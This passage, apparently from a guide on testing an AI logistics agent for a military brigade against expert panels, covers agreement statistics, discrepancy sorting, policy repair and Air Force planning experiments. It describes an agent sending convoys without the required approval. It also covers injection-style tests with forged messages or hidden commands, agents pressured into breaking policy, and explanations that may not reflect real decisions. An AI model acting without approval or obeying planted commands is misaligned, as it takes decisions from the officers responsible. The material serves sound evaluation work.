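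| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patient received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
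| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65 per cent, while the five Stanford specialists averaged only 55.5 per cent, although three of them were qualified to serve as evaluators themselves. Without that comparison, MYCIN's score would look poor. The evaluators did not know who had written each prescription, so their ratings reflected disagreements about medicine rather than bias against a machine or in favour of a famous colleague. In one case, four evaluators prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had. The other four added a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable, so MYCIN's treatment failed to win a majority even though half the evaluators had chosen it.

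MYCIN was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and the 80 ratings covered only ten cases, so the study does not establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. Yu and colleagues call the small number of cases their main limitation and attribute it to the time the evaluators needed. They expected more agreement on routine cases and said further studies in clinics should examine the program's effect on patients.

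Experiments with Air Force planning software have also used expert ratings of machine and human plans. The constructed brigade can make its own human comparison with little extra work by checking each member's preferred action against the acceptable sets of the other members who read the case. If the logisticians' choices pass 85 per cent of the time, there is little sense in requiring 95 per cent from the agent, though this allowance does not apply to hard limits.

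MYCIN's evaluators judged whether a prescription was acceptable after reading it, whereas the brigade's panel decides in advance which plans are acceptable. Persuasive wording in the agent's plan therefore can't lead the panel to expand the acceptable set. However, the set may omit a good plan, and only a review after the test can correct that.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The panel first practises on 100 resupply plans that people wrote, marking each as acceptable or not. Suppose the major and the battalion supply officer both accept 70 and both reject 14. The major alone accepts another 10, and the supply officer alone accepts 6. They agree on 84 plans, so their observed agreement is 0.84.

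Some of that agreement would occur even if neither had read the plans. The major accepts 80 of the 100 and the supply officer 76. If they handed out acceptances at random at those rates, they would both accept a plan with probability 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.608 and both reject it with probability 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.048. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of the two, 0.656. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the pair has filled:

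kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.53.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With only 100 plans, the estimate is rough, and a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.33 to 0.74.

*Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* (Li, Gao and Yu, 2023) explains that Cohen's kappa works for exactly two raters and assumes that neither influences the other. If the supply officer has seen the major's ratings, kappa will exaggerate their agreement. Seven members form 21 pairs, and the brigade can calculate kappa for each. A member who has a low kappa with all the others may have misunderstood the form or may know something the others don't.

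Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the plans are good. Suppose the two officers both accept 83 plans and both reject 1, and the 10 and 6 plans they disagree on stay the same. They still agree on 84 plans, but chance agreement rises to about 0.835 and kappa falls to 0.03. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of studies in which several observers read the same medical images, warns about this effect. The practice set should therefore include a fair number of bad plans, and anyone reporting a kappa should give the four counts behind it.

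There is no general pass mark for kappa. The review notes that most studies label their kappas "moderate", "substantial" and so on, using a scale that its inventors called arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that kappas from different studies cannot be compared reliably.

If members sort actions into preferred, acceptable and forbidden, the brigade can use weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between neighbouring categories as less serious than one between preferred and forbidden. With linear weights and three categories, a one-step disagreement counts as half an agreement. The choice of weights can change the result substantially, so the brigade should make it before seeing any ratings. When Li, Gao and Yu reanalysed how well a radiologist's assessments of 31 patients matched a reference standard, they got a kappa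 of 0.57 without weights, 0.67 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic weights.

A low kappa means that the brigade's experts apply different standards, so matching any one of them would prove little. Even a kappa of 1 does not show that the experts are right, because they may have learned the same bad habit from the same predecessor.

### What to do when experts disagree

Many disagreements are about facts, and discussion can settle those. Suppose six members would use the northern road but the motor sergeant refuses, because loaded tankers have been sliding off its second bend since the frost began. If the brigade knew this at 22:00, the scenario writers should add it to the record. The panel then answers again, and the agent receives the same fact. The clerk keeps the original answers for calculating kappa, because answers revised after discussion are no longer independent.

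Other disagreements remain after the discussion. For example, four members might send two tankers and reject any larger convoy, to keep a reserve for the next battalion that runs short, while the other three would send all four tankers. If neither group can show that the other's plan breaks a rule or leaves a battalion without fuel, both plans belong in the acceptable set. A majority vote would exclude the larger convoy, and the agent would be penalised for a choice that three experienced people would have made. The brigade therefore includes any action that at least three of the seven members accept, unless someone can name a rule in the written policy that it breaks.

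Each addition to the sets makes the test easier to pass. After widening them, the brigade should rerun the simple policies it used to check its scenarios, excluding the held-out scenarios. If "repeat yesterday's plan" now succeeds in 70 of the remaining 80 routine cases, up from 52, the panel has been too generous.

A vote is also the wrong way to settle a dispute about priorities. In the fuel example, members may agree on every fact and still differ over whether the attack matters more than the river crossing, which logisticians have no authority to decide. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which draws on Australian military doctrine, describes the commander's intent as a concise expression of an operation's purpose, method and end state that lets subordinates act without further orders. It also makes the commander responsible for making sure everyone understands the problem they must solve.

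The panel should therefore put the question to the brigade commander in a sentence or two, and the staff should write the answer into the policy. If the commander replies that it depends on the day, the policy should require the agent to call whenever the two priorities conflict, and the acceptable set should contain only plans that begin with a call.

### Checking what an instruction means

Experts and agents can also disagree because they interpret the same words differently. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a check called Interpretive Alignment Testing. Military operators write typical instructions as they would really word them and document precisely what each one means. A separate team prepares misleading contexts with false intelligence reports, faked sensor data or commands hidden in text the agent will read. The agent receives each instruction in both a clean context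 and a misleading one. Evaluators infer how the agent interpreted each instruction from its actions and, where available, its written reasoning.

The brigade could test the instruction "Keep the northern battalion moving." The panel might define this as keeping the battalion's forecast fuel above 4,000 gallons without pushing any other battalion below its own safety level. In the manipulated context, the agent receives a forged message that the northern battalion has only 1,000 gallons left. The agent meets the panel's definition if it asks the battalion to confirm and calls the duty officer, but not if it empties the artillery's tankers, even if it treated the message as true.

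Sahoo combines the results in an Interpretive Alignment Score:

score = 1 − (average distance between the intended meaning and the agent's reading),

where each distance runs from 0 for a perfect reading to 1 for a completely wrong one. The agency that buys the system sets the minimum score for deployment.

An average score can hide a dangerous mistake. If the brigade tests ten instructions in two contexts each, one complete misreading among the 20 results gives a score of 0.95, the same as 20 trivial deviations of 0.05 each. Sahoo also proposes monitoring the score during operations, with an alert when it drops below 0.7. Six complete misreadings out of 20 would give exactly 0.7 and not trigger the alert. The brigade would do better to list every misreading and report the clean and manipulated contexts separately.

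Nobody appears to have published a trial of the test. Sahoo illustrates the wider framework with an invented mission of eight surveillance drones. He acknowledges that its measures need empirical calibration and that the distance function is an open problem. But the first half of the procedure doesn't need a distance function. If the seven members separately write down what "keep moving" means and produce three different meanings, the instruction needs rewriting before any agent receives it.

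### Experts and automated judges

Drug companies face a similar lack of reference answers. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, based on 113 sources and interviews with 18 specialists. Where no gold standard exists, the framework relies on structured adjudication by subject-matter experts. For an agent that ranks hospitals as possible clinical trial sites, for example, testers first set acceptance criteria, then compare the rankings with past site choices and have clinical operations staff review them.

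Burugupalli and colleagues say their examples do not yet establish how well the framework performs as a validation method. They plan to evaluate it on three to five systems over 12 to 18 months, and may measure whether independent validators assign the same level of risk to a system. That would be useful, but validators could agree that an agent is high-risk and still disagree about whether it chose the right hospital.

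A brigade short of expert time could use a language model to pick out the runs that a logistician should read first. Richard and colleagues consider automated judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. They report that no automated judge performed well on every type of task in the first benchmark that compared such judges with expert annotations. Verdicts changed when researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. Burugupalli and colleagues also want automated judges to supplement experts where the results influence clinical decisions.

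### Local habit, rank and padded orders

The main objection to the method is that the experts may be a poor standard. They may repeat what the unit has always done, such as calling stocks "red" at 70 per cent. The sergeants may write what they expect the major to want, even when they answer alone. The insiders may protect their own brigade at the expense of others.

Waller (2026), in *C4 Decision Architecture for Contested Sustainment*, argues that dispersed units will over-order when they don't know how soon supplies will arrive and the consequences of running out are severe. He calls this "rational risk behavior" rather than indiscipline. It does harm when many units do it at once, because their inflated orders use up transport needed for supplies the fighting requires. Waller offers no data for military units, but as an illustration, suppose four battalions each need 5,000 gallons of fuel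 a day and order a fifth more. Together they order 24,000 gallons when they need 20,000. If the brigade adds another fifth for its own protection, it requests 28,800 gallons, 44 per cent more than its battalions need.

An expert panel may reproduce that padding in its acceptable sets. The test would then mark a 20,000-gallon order as wrong, and developers who adjusted the agent to pass would teach it to over-order.

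Including outside members only partly solves this problem. The member from the higher headquarters knows what other brigades go without when this one orders more than it needs, and the member from the other brigade can question a local rule that everyone else takes for granted. But both trained in the same army and may share its habits, and neither knows the local roads. Outsiders can also disagree with each other, as MYCIN's evaluators did even though all of them came from outside Stanford. Under the three-member rule, the two outsiders cannot add an action to the acceptable set by themselves, or remove one that the five insiders accept unless it breaks a rule. The brigade should therefore mark every scenario where the two outsiders disagree with the five insiders, and show those cases to the commander.

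Written reasons reveal some of the padding in experts' estimates. Anyone with the road log can check "order 6,000 gallons because the road closes one day in five", whereas "order 6,000 to be safe" shows that nobody has done the calculation. Reading the reasons aloud without names also helps the panel weigh a sergeant's argument and a major's more equally. However, people can find respectable reasons for a habit, and in a panel this small they may recognise whose reasons they are hearing.

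The brigade can also look at outcomes. If battalions received an extra 1,000 gallons on 200 days and used it on only ten, the panel should reconsider its judgment, but not assume the extra was wasted, since it may have kept a battalion moving on those ten days. Records can't show what would have happened under a different order, and a year of them may not include the kind of emergency the extra was meant for.

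The comparison also depends on what the brigade counts as a good outcome. The doctors who treated the ten meningitis patients never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A logistics check that counts only shortages would similarly reward padded orders. It also has to count the fuel that came back unused, the truck hours spent carrying it, and the deliveries that other units missed. The brigade's log won't include those missed deliveries, so the member from the higher headquarters will have to supply that figure.

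## Sorting discrepancies into policy gaps and acceptable divergences

Suppose the constructed brigade has run the agent five times on each of the 120 scenarios it did not hold out. In 96 of them, every run stayed inside the panel's acceptable set. In the other 24, at least one run fell outside it, and the brigade has to explain these discrepancies.

The brigade sorts discrepancies into five classes because some are neither policy gaps nor acceptable divergences. If the agent sends a loaded tanker over a bridge that is too weak for it, the action is unacceptable, but the policy already forbids it, so the fault lies in the agent. Discrepancies can also come from mistakes by the panel or by the people who wrote the scenario.

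| Class | Cause | Routine cases | Edge cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable divergence | The agent's plan is lawful, within policy and not much worse than the panel's | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Policy gap | The policy is silent, ambiguous, contradictory or wrong for the situation | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Agent error | The policy was clear, but the agent broke it or misread the facts | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert error | The panel misread the facts or the policy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
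| Faulty scenario | The record was wrong, or the agent and the panel saw different versions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All discrepancies | | 10 | 14 | 24 |

### Six questions in a fixed order

Two sorters, who neither sat on the panel nor work for the developers, ask the same questions about every discrepancy.

1. Is the scenario sound? If an error in the record could explain the disagreement, the sorters class it as a faulty scenario and stop.
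2. Does the discrepancy recur on repeated runs? The answer does not decide the class, but it helps to find the cause.
3. Did the agent break a hard limit? If so, the action can't be an acceptable divergence, and the sorters only need question 4 to find out why it happened.
4. Did the policy clearly settle the matter? If it did, and the agent broke it or misread the facts, this is an agent error. If the agent broke a hard limit because another rule required it to, this is a policy gap.
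5. Does the panel still reject the action after seeing the agent's reasons? If it does, the policy has allowed something the unit does not want, which is a policy gap. If the panel discovers that its own acceptable set rested on a mistake, this is an expert error.
6. Is the projected loss within the agreed margin? If it is, this is an acceptable divergence. If not, it is a policy gap, even if the panel has come to like the plan.

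Sorting a discrepancy starts with checking the scenario, because every later answer depends on the record. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, re-examined the airline customer-service test that a program returning empty responses could partly pass. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the agents had to follow. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that 13 agents completed in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

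However, the researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were likely to find faults that lowered scores. A brigade that inspects only its discrepancies will have the same bias, so the sorters should also check some of the 96 matches for scenarios that were too easy to pass.

In the constructed brigade's one faulty scenario, the delivery deadline was in local time and the convoy log was in Greenwich time. Only the panel noticed the mismatch, but the record did not show which time zone applied. The writers therefore correct the record, and both the panel and the agent redo the scenario.

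A discrepancy in all five runs suggests a stable cause, such as a rule the agent always applies. A discrepancy in only one run may come from an ambiguous instruction or an occasional slip, but it still counts. An agent that goes wrong on one run in ten has a 59 per cent chance of completing five runs without error (0.9^5 = 0.59), so the brigade could easily have missed the problem.

### When a policy fails to settle the matter

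Computer scientists have worked out precise versions of question 4 by writing policies in formal logic. In Gelfond and Lobo's 2008 policy language, a policy consists of authorizations, which state what an agent may do, and obligations, which state what it must or must not do. *APIA* (Meyer and Inclezan, 2021) uses this language to build agents that check their own plans. An action is strongly compliant with the authorizations if the rules permit it, non-compliant if they prohibit it, and weakly compliant if they do neither.

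The brigade's sorters usually treat a non-compliant action as an agent error. They take a weakly compliant action to mean that the policy is silent or unclear, so they leave the decision to the panel. If the panel rejects a strongly compliant action, either the rule is wrong for the situation or the panel has made a mistake.

*An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) presents a program that finds four kinds of defect in these policies and shows the policy's author which sentences cause them. The examples in the last column are from the constructed brigade.

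| Defect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | No applicable rule says whether the agent may act | Nothing covers a call that the duty officer does not answer |
| Inconsistency | One strict rule permits the action and another forbids it | Tankers may use any open road; tankers may not use a road that nobody has patrolled today |
| Ambiguity | Two rules that allow exceptions conflict, and neither has priority | Normally supply the main effort first; normally supply the battalion with the lowest stocks first |
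| Conflict of duty and permission | The policy requires an action that it also forbids | Medical supplies must arrive within four hours; no convoy may leave after dark |

Inclezan takes an example from Gelfond and Lobo, in which one rule forbids officers to command a mission they authorised and another allows colonels to do so. A person would assume that colonels are an exception. She argues that the engineer who translates the policy into logic should not assume this, because the policy's author knows the subject better.

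A policy can pass all these checks and still be wrong. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) gives the standard definition of a categorical policy as one whose rules yield exactly one consistent set of conclusions in every state. A policy that always sends fuel to the main effort could meet that definition and still result in the loss of the river crossing. Formal checks also start only after somebody has translated the policy, and the translator may give a vague word such as "ask" a single meaning without anyone noticing.

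### A delivery that arrives 40 minutes late

One routine scenario begins at 14:00 with four tankers at the depot, each holding 2,500 gallons. The artillery battalion and the southern infantry battalion each need 3,500 gallons. The panel would send two tankers to each battalion, and the infantry would get its fuel at 15:30. The acceptable set requires both deliveries by 16:00.

The agent puts the 7,000 gallons into three tankers and sends them to both battalions in turn. They reach the artillery at 15:00, unload for half an hour, and drive another 40 minutes to the infantry, arriving at 16:10. This is 40 minutes later than in the panel's plan, but the fourth tanker is still at the depot with a full load.

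The sorters find nothing wrong with the record. The agent chose the same plan in all five runs and broke no hard limit. Under the policy, it may choose trucks and routes by itself as long as stocks stay above the safety level. The infantry had 6,500 gallons at 14:00 and uses 500 an hour, so it should have about 5,400 left at 16:10, which is above the safety level of 4,000. The plan is within policy, and the panel has to say whether it still objects.

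The three members who judged this case see the plan before the agent's reasons and record an answer after each, so that the brigade can tell whether persuasive wording changed their minds. The most useful reason compares the plan with the one they expected. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a system that generates explanations of this kind for a program that schedules hospital nurses. The program loses points for each rule it breaks, such as five for leaving a shift short of nurses, plus one for each missing nurse, and three for splitting a nurse's days off. When a user asks about a decision, the system works out what would have happened under a different decision and reports the undesirable result.

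In the same form, the agent's reason for using one convoy is that two convoys would have left no tanker for an emergency. None of the three members had thought of serving both battalions with one convoy, and all three withdraw their objection. The sorters then apply the margin test:

loss(agent) − loss(expert) ≤ margin.

Here the loss is the projected delay past the time the infantry battalion asked for. The battalion asked for 15:30, so the panel's plan has a loss of 0 minutes and the agent's has a loss of 40. Before the test, the commander set a margin of 60 minutes for fuel, 30 for ammunition and 0 for medical supplies. The 40-minute difference is within the fuel margin, so this is an acceptable divergence.

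Kirgis and colleagues argue that the organisation deploying an agent knows best which risks matter and how much of each it can tolerate. But it has to make these judgments before it sees the results. Otherwise, staff who already like the agent could see a 70-minute delay and set the acceptable margin at 75 minutes so that the agent passes.

The calculation should use what was known at 14:00, including how uncertain it was. Suppose the road log shows that the last leg takes 55 minutes on about one trip in ten. The delay would then be 55 minutes, which is still within the margin. If the delay were 80 minutes, the sorters would need to know whether the commander's margin applied to an average day or a bad one.

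The spare tanker helped persuade the panel, but it doesn't count in the agent's favor in the formula. If the formula subtracted 45 minutes for each tanker kept in reserve, a delivery 100 minutes late would count as 55 minutes late and pass. The brigade could set a separate margin for truck hours, but it should not let savings in one place offset delays in another unless the commander has agreed how much delay a given saving can offset.

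The sorters also have to keep measuring delays against the panel's original plan. If 16:10 became the new standard, the next version of the agent could arrive at 17:00 and count as only 50 minutes late, even though the infantry would wait 90 minutes longer than the panel intended.

### A call that nobody answers

The policy gap comes from a variant of the bridge case in which the duty officer doesn't answer the agent. The agent must ask the duty officer before it sends the convoy on the five-hour detour, and the northern battalion should have about 6,000 gallons left at 22:00.

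In three of the five runs, the agent held the convoy at the depot and kept calling. In the other two, it called once, got no answer, and sent all four tankers north. Both actions are outside the acceptable set, which requires the agent to try other officers and the convoy to leave by 23:30.

The record is sound, since it lists the operations officer as reachable all night. No hard limit is involved. The policy requires the agent to "ask the duty officer" but does not specify whether an unanswered call counts as asking, or whom to call next. The split between the runs is consistent with this ambiguity, since the agent appears to have read the same words in two ways.

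The panel reads the reasons for both actions and rejects them again. A battalion that burns 500 gallons an hour and gets no fuel will fall below its safety level at 02:00 and run dry at 10:00. Sending the convoy without approval would keep the battalion from running dry, but it would take the decision away from the officers responsible for it. This is a policy gap, and the sorters do not need the margin test.

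### A loaded tanker on a weak bridge

In one of five runs of another routine scenario, the agent sent a loaded tanker over a bridge rated at 24 tons. The tanker weighs 19 tons empty and about 27 with its fuel. The policy forbids the crossing as a hard limit, and the record listed both weights. The agent's action log shows that it used the weight from the column for empty vehicles. This is an agent error because the policy was clear and the agent misread the facts.

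Hard limits are outside the margin test because a margin would let people weigh a breach against the time it saves. The shorter route would have brought the fuel 50 minutes earlier than the panel's plan, so the agent would have passed the margin test easily, with a difference of −50. Someone could also argue that engineers build a safety factor into bridge ratings and that the tanker would probably have got across. But the commander has already decided that no time saved is worth the risk of losing a crew and blocking the road, and nobody has good figures for how often an overloaded bridge fails.

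A stronger instruction would not guarantee that the agent obeys the bridge's weight limit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that written instructions make a violation less likely but cannot prevent one, and recommends checks that run outside the agent. Two of the three authors are affiliated with a company, Kyvvu, and the paper reports no experiment, but its argument is simple enough to apply here. A separate program can compare the loaded weight with the bridge rating and block the order if the weight is too high, whatever the agent has concluded.

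The bridge error and the unanswered call need different fixes. Adding "use the loaded weight" to the policy might prevent this mistake, but the agent could still read the wrong column when it checks a ferry or a tunnel, so the developers have to correct how it reads the vehicle table. If they also fixed the unanswered call by training the agent to ring the operations officer, they would be deciding who may act for the duty officer. That rule would exist only in the software, and the next version might lose it. Nobody could call the loss an error, because the written policy would still not cover the case.

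When a discrepancy comes from an expert error, the panel corrects its acceptable set and the clerk keeps the original. In one of the two cases, the three members who judged it had overlooked a noon delivery of 3,000 gallons, and the agent had correctly sent less fuel than they required. After the set is corrected, someone should check whether the same members missed similar entries in other scenarios, including those where the agent agreed with them.

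### Seven delays to the same battalion

All nine acceptable divergences passed the margin test, but seven of them delay supplies to the southern infantry battalion by an average of 40 minutes.

If each divergence were equally likely to affect any of the four battalions, there would be about a 0.5 per cent chance that one of them had at least seven of the nine. But the southern battalion may receive more deliveries than the others. If it received half of them, it would have a 9 per cent chance of seven or more divergences. The sorters should compare the divergences with each battalion's share of deliveries before they look for a cause.

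The southern battalion is at the end of the longest road, so it comes last whenever the agent combines deliveries to save a truck. Six of the seven delays occurred in the 80 routine cases, a rate of 7.5 per cent. Over a year of 1,600 decisions, this would mean about 120 late deliveries and 80 hours of waiting, all for the same battalion. Its supply officer would soon start ordering early and requesting more than the battalion needs.

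The delays can also add up within a day. Every scenario starts with the trucks in their recorded positions, but in service a truck that arrives 40 minutes late also returns late, which delays the next delivery. The brigade should run a few whole days continuously to see how much delay builds up.

Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar problem in office software. An agent is permitted to read a confidential database and to send an email, but if it does one after the other, it may leak the data. Checking each step alone will miss the violation. Similarly, if each delivery is checked only against its own margin, a hundred small delays can all pass and together harm a battalion.

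The seven cases remain acceptable divergences because none was wrong individually. The pattern goes to the commander as a separate finding about the priority policy. The commander might cap such delays at 90 minutes per battalion per week, after which the agent must serve that battalion first or call the duty officer. Or the commander might accept the pattern if the southern battalion is in reserve and can wait.

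### Repairing the policy

Every policy gap gets a deadline and an owner who can change the rule. The operations officer owns the gap concerning the unanswered call. He drafts an amendment under which the agent must not treat an unanswered call as permission. After 15 minutes without an answer, it must call the operations officer and then the deputy commander. If nobody has answered after 45 minutes, it may send the convoy by any open road. The commander has to approve the 45-minute rule because it gives the agent new authority.

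The brigade then reruns all 120 scenarios. The agent now handles the bridge variant correctly, but a case that used to match no longer does. In that case, the headquarters is moving and nobody can answer for an hour. The agent's plan would delay medical supplies, but no battalion is short of anything, so the right action is to wait. Under the new rule, the agent waits 45 minutes and then sends the trucks.

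The operations officer has to find the relevant difference between the two cases. Waiting would let a battalion's stocks fall below the safety level in the bridge variant, but not during the headquarters move. He adds this as a condition, and the brigade runs the whole set again. Both cases stay in the set permanently, so any later amendment must also produce the right decision in both.

Maintainers of early expert systems knew this problem well. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* notes that adding rules was easy but invariably affected the system's existing performance. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, describes a method that grew out of maintaining Garvan ES1, a medical system that added clinical comments to laboratory reports for general practitioners.

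The method, known as ripple-down rules, stores the case that prompted each correction. Compton and Jansen developed it and explained their reasoning in *A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition* (1990). According to the University of New South Wales page *Ripple Down Rules*, they argued that experts can only justify a conclusion in a particular context, not explain how they reached it, so rules should come from real cases, one correction at a time. In a passage that Richards quotes, they called the stored "cornerstone cases" the most important resource for maintenance and described checking all of them after every change.

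In Richards's example of the procedure, a system has a rule that an animal that croaks is a frog, and it has stored the frog that prompted the rule. When a toad croaks, the system classifies it as a frog. The expert leaves the rule unchanged and adds an exception to it, which requires him to pick a feature that separates the toad from the stored frog, such as the toad's short back legs. The operations officer did the same when he compared the bridge variant with the headquarters move.

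The method worked on a large scale. Kang, Preston and Compton's *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* reports that a pathology system went into use with about 200 rules and grew to about 1,800, all added by an expert without a programmer's help. A later laboratory had more than 16,000 rules, according to UNSW's page.

A brigade can copy this practice, but it can't guarantee that an amendment's effects will stay local. In ripple-down rules they do, because an exception applies only where the rule above it has already fired. A policy written in prose has no such structure, so a new sentence may change how a language model interprets the rest of the page. The agent may also behave differently from one run to the next. After each amendment, the brigade therefore has to repeat all 120 scenarios several times, including those that seem unrelated to it.

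### Patches that fit only the known cases

A rule can pass every stored case for a bad reason. Suppose the bridge closed on a freezing night and the headquarters moved in June. An amendment that lets the agent act alone "when the temperature is below freezing" would separate the two cases, but it would leave a battalion without fuel the next time a bridge closed in summer.

Kang and colleagues tested how well corrections carry over to new cases, using data on chess positions, tic-tac-toe and medical reports. They corrected their systems on up to three-quarters of the cases and measured the errors on the rest. Simulated experts supplied the corrections, and every new rule had to exclude the stored cases that it didn't fit. The systems made about as many errors on new cases as a machine-learning program, as long as the simulated expert used at least some relevant knowledge rather than choosing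 the distinguishing features at random.

The experiment probably makes the method look better than it is. The researchers built the simulated experts from all the data, including the quarter they used for testing, and they did no statistical analysis. But the experiment still shows why passing the stored cases is not enough. A rule's owner should be able to say why its condition matters, and the held-out scenarios should come after the last amendment.

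Even then, the agent will eventually meet a situation that resembles none of the scenarios. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes software that detects when a case is beyond its competence and requests help. The brigade can make a crude version by listing the range of conditions it has tested. If the longest route in the scenarios takes six hours, the agent must call the duty officer before using a nine-hour route.

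### Keeping the sorting honest

The results depend heavily on who sorts the discrepancies. The agent matched the panel in 96 of 120 scenarios, or 80 per cent. Counting the nine acceptable divergences as well raises the figure to 87.5 per cent. If an officer who wanted the agent in service relabelled the policy gaps and agent errors as acceptable too, the figure would reach 97.5 per cent without any change in the agent's behaviour.

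The fixed margins and the rule that a broken hard limit can never be acceptable make this harder. The two sorters also work separately and compare their answers only when both have finished. If they agree on 20 of the 24 discrepancies, a third person decides the other four. Until then, the brigade treats each of those four as the more serious of the two proposed classes. The final report gives both the original 80 per cent and the figure after sorting.

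Two sorters from the same headquarters may feel the same pressure to approve the agent, so one should come from outside. Hiding some human plans among the agent's also helps. If the panel rejects a 40-minute delay when a lieutenant proposes it but accepts the same delay from the agent, or vice versa, the problem is the panel's inconsistent judgment.

A match can also be misleading, because the agent may reach a good plan by bad reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues illustrate this with 13 of the airline test's sound tasks, in each of which a simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the test overall, but in these tasks customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often.

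The brigade therefore reads the agent's action logs, which record what it looked up, wrote and ordered. Five runs of 120 scenarios produce 600 logs, which would take 150 hours to read at 15 minutes each. The reviewers read all 120 logs from scenarios with discrepancies and one log from each scenario that matched, which takes 54 hours. Suppose they find two matches in which the agent used yesterday's fuel report, and the battalion happened to have the same amount of fuel today. The plans were acceptable, but the developers should treat these cases as agent errors.

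Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of a test is to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a success that depends on luck won't predict much. They are responding to the objection that only results matter. Their argument is convincing for the fuel report, since yesterday's figure will usually be wrong even if the fuel arrives this time.

However, the agent's written explanation in the logs may not describe what produced its decision. The record of what the agent opened and when is better evidence, because a report it never opened can't have influenced the plan. The brigade can also test a stated reason by changing the facts. If the agent combined the two fuel deliveries to keep a tanker in reserve, it should send two separate convoys when the depot has a fifth tanker. If it still sends one, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete, and the panel should vote again without considering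 the explanation.

### What the commander receives

The record for each discrepancy lists the versions of the agent and the policy, the number of runs affected, both sorters' answers, the final class, the projected loss, the owner of any repair and the result of the retest. It also includes any objections.

By the last rerun, the agent handles the repaired cases correctly and still matches the panel in every case where it did before. The brigade then tests it on the 30 held-out scenarios, and it matches the panel in 26. Three of the other four are acceptable divergences, and one is a policy gap, in which two battalions share a tanker and both of their officers give it orders. There are no serious failures.

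The panel's recommendation should judge the adequacy of the testing separately from the agent's performance, because an agent can do well in a test that was too small. Under the rules for major American weapons programmes, the Pentagon's test director must give one opinion on whether the testing was adequate and another on whether the results confirm that the equipment is effective and suitable for combat, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. A brigade has no such official role, but the distinction is still useful.

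The 80 routine scenarios included only 8 deliveries of medical supplies and 12 of ammunition. Even if the agent had no serious failures in these, its true rate of serious failure could be as high as 31 per cent for medical supplies and 22 per cent for ammunition. The panel reports that the testing was inadequate for both and advises the commander to leave these deliveries to the staff.

For fuel, rations and water, the panel advises that an officer approve the agent's plans until the agent has completed 80 fresh cases without a serious failure. The corrected agent has been tested on only 20 new routine cases, all held out, so the upper bound on its serious failure rate is still about 14 per cent. Judging the 80 cases would take the panel about 48 hours.

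The panel adds four conditions. A program outside the agent must enforce the hard limits. The staff must count the delays to each battalion every week. Officers must handle shared tankers themselves, because amending the rule for them now would change the policy after its final test. If the vendor replaces the agent's model, the permission lapses until the new version has passed the whole scenario set and a new group of held-out scenarios.

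## Air Force experiments comparing machine and human plans

In 2025 the US Air Force gave planning problems to both software and military crews and compared the results in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The experiments covered battle management, the directing of aircraft, weapons and sensors during a fight. Fuel, routes and damaged air bases were only part of the problem, so a high score is not evidence that a system can supply a brigade.

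The Air Force uses a model that divides command and control into more than 50 decisions, and each experiment in 2025 covered one type of decision. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part in both DASH 2 and DASH 3. The Air Force has not named the companies.

### DASH 2 and its 6,000 solutions

DASH 2 took place over two weeks in July 2025. The software had to rank the weapon systems available to destroy a given target. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), a battle manager explains that this is slow work for people because a single target may need one weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. The developers watched crews work without software, then built their tools and improved them with advice from the battle managers. The final demonstrations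 compared crews using the software with crews working without it, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the office that led the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster, with error rates "commensurate with human error". In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who works with the same office, said the software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff generated three in about 16 minutes. By his figures, the software finished about 120 times faster and produced about 400 times as many plans per minute. Neither officer explained why their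 figures differed.

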